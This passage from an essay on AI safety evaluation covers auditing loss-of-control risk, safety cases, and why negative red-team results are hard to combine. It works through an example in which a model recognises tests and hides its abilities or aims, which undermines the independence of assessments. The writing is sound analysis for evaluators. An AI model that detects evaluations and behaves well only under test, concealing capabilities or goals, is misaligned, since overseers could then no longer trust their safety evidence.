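In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related complaint about the larger risk of humans losing control of AI. Cotra argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about this risk that others could cleanly verify or disprove, so it is premature to talk of auditing them. A bound on a failure rate is a claim that others could check, but it covers only a small part of that risk.

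A third position is that a negative result can be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The best argument for this position is that no single piece of evidence has to be conclusive. A model might be too weak to cause a catastrophe, show no sign of a tendency to cause one, and work under monitoring that would probably catch an attempt. The red team's result then needs to support only one of these claims. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each kind of evidence could contribute, to keep the confidence placed in a safety case within what its evidence allows. But Kaur has not worked out how to add up different kinds of evidence, and doubts that the idea would work in real safety cases.

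Negative results are hard to combine because one weakness can affect several of them. Suppose a safe model would always pass each of three assessments, and an unsafe model would pass each one time in five. If the results are independent, three passes divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 125. But if there is also a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises all three as tests and behaves well throughout, three passes divide the odds by only about nine. Anthropic lists both hidden capabilities and unnoticed evaluation awareness among the limitations of its risk report. A model that recognised its tests could conceal its abilities in one assessment and its aims in another.
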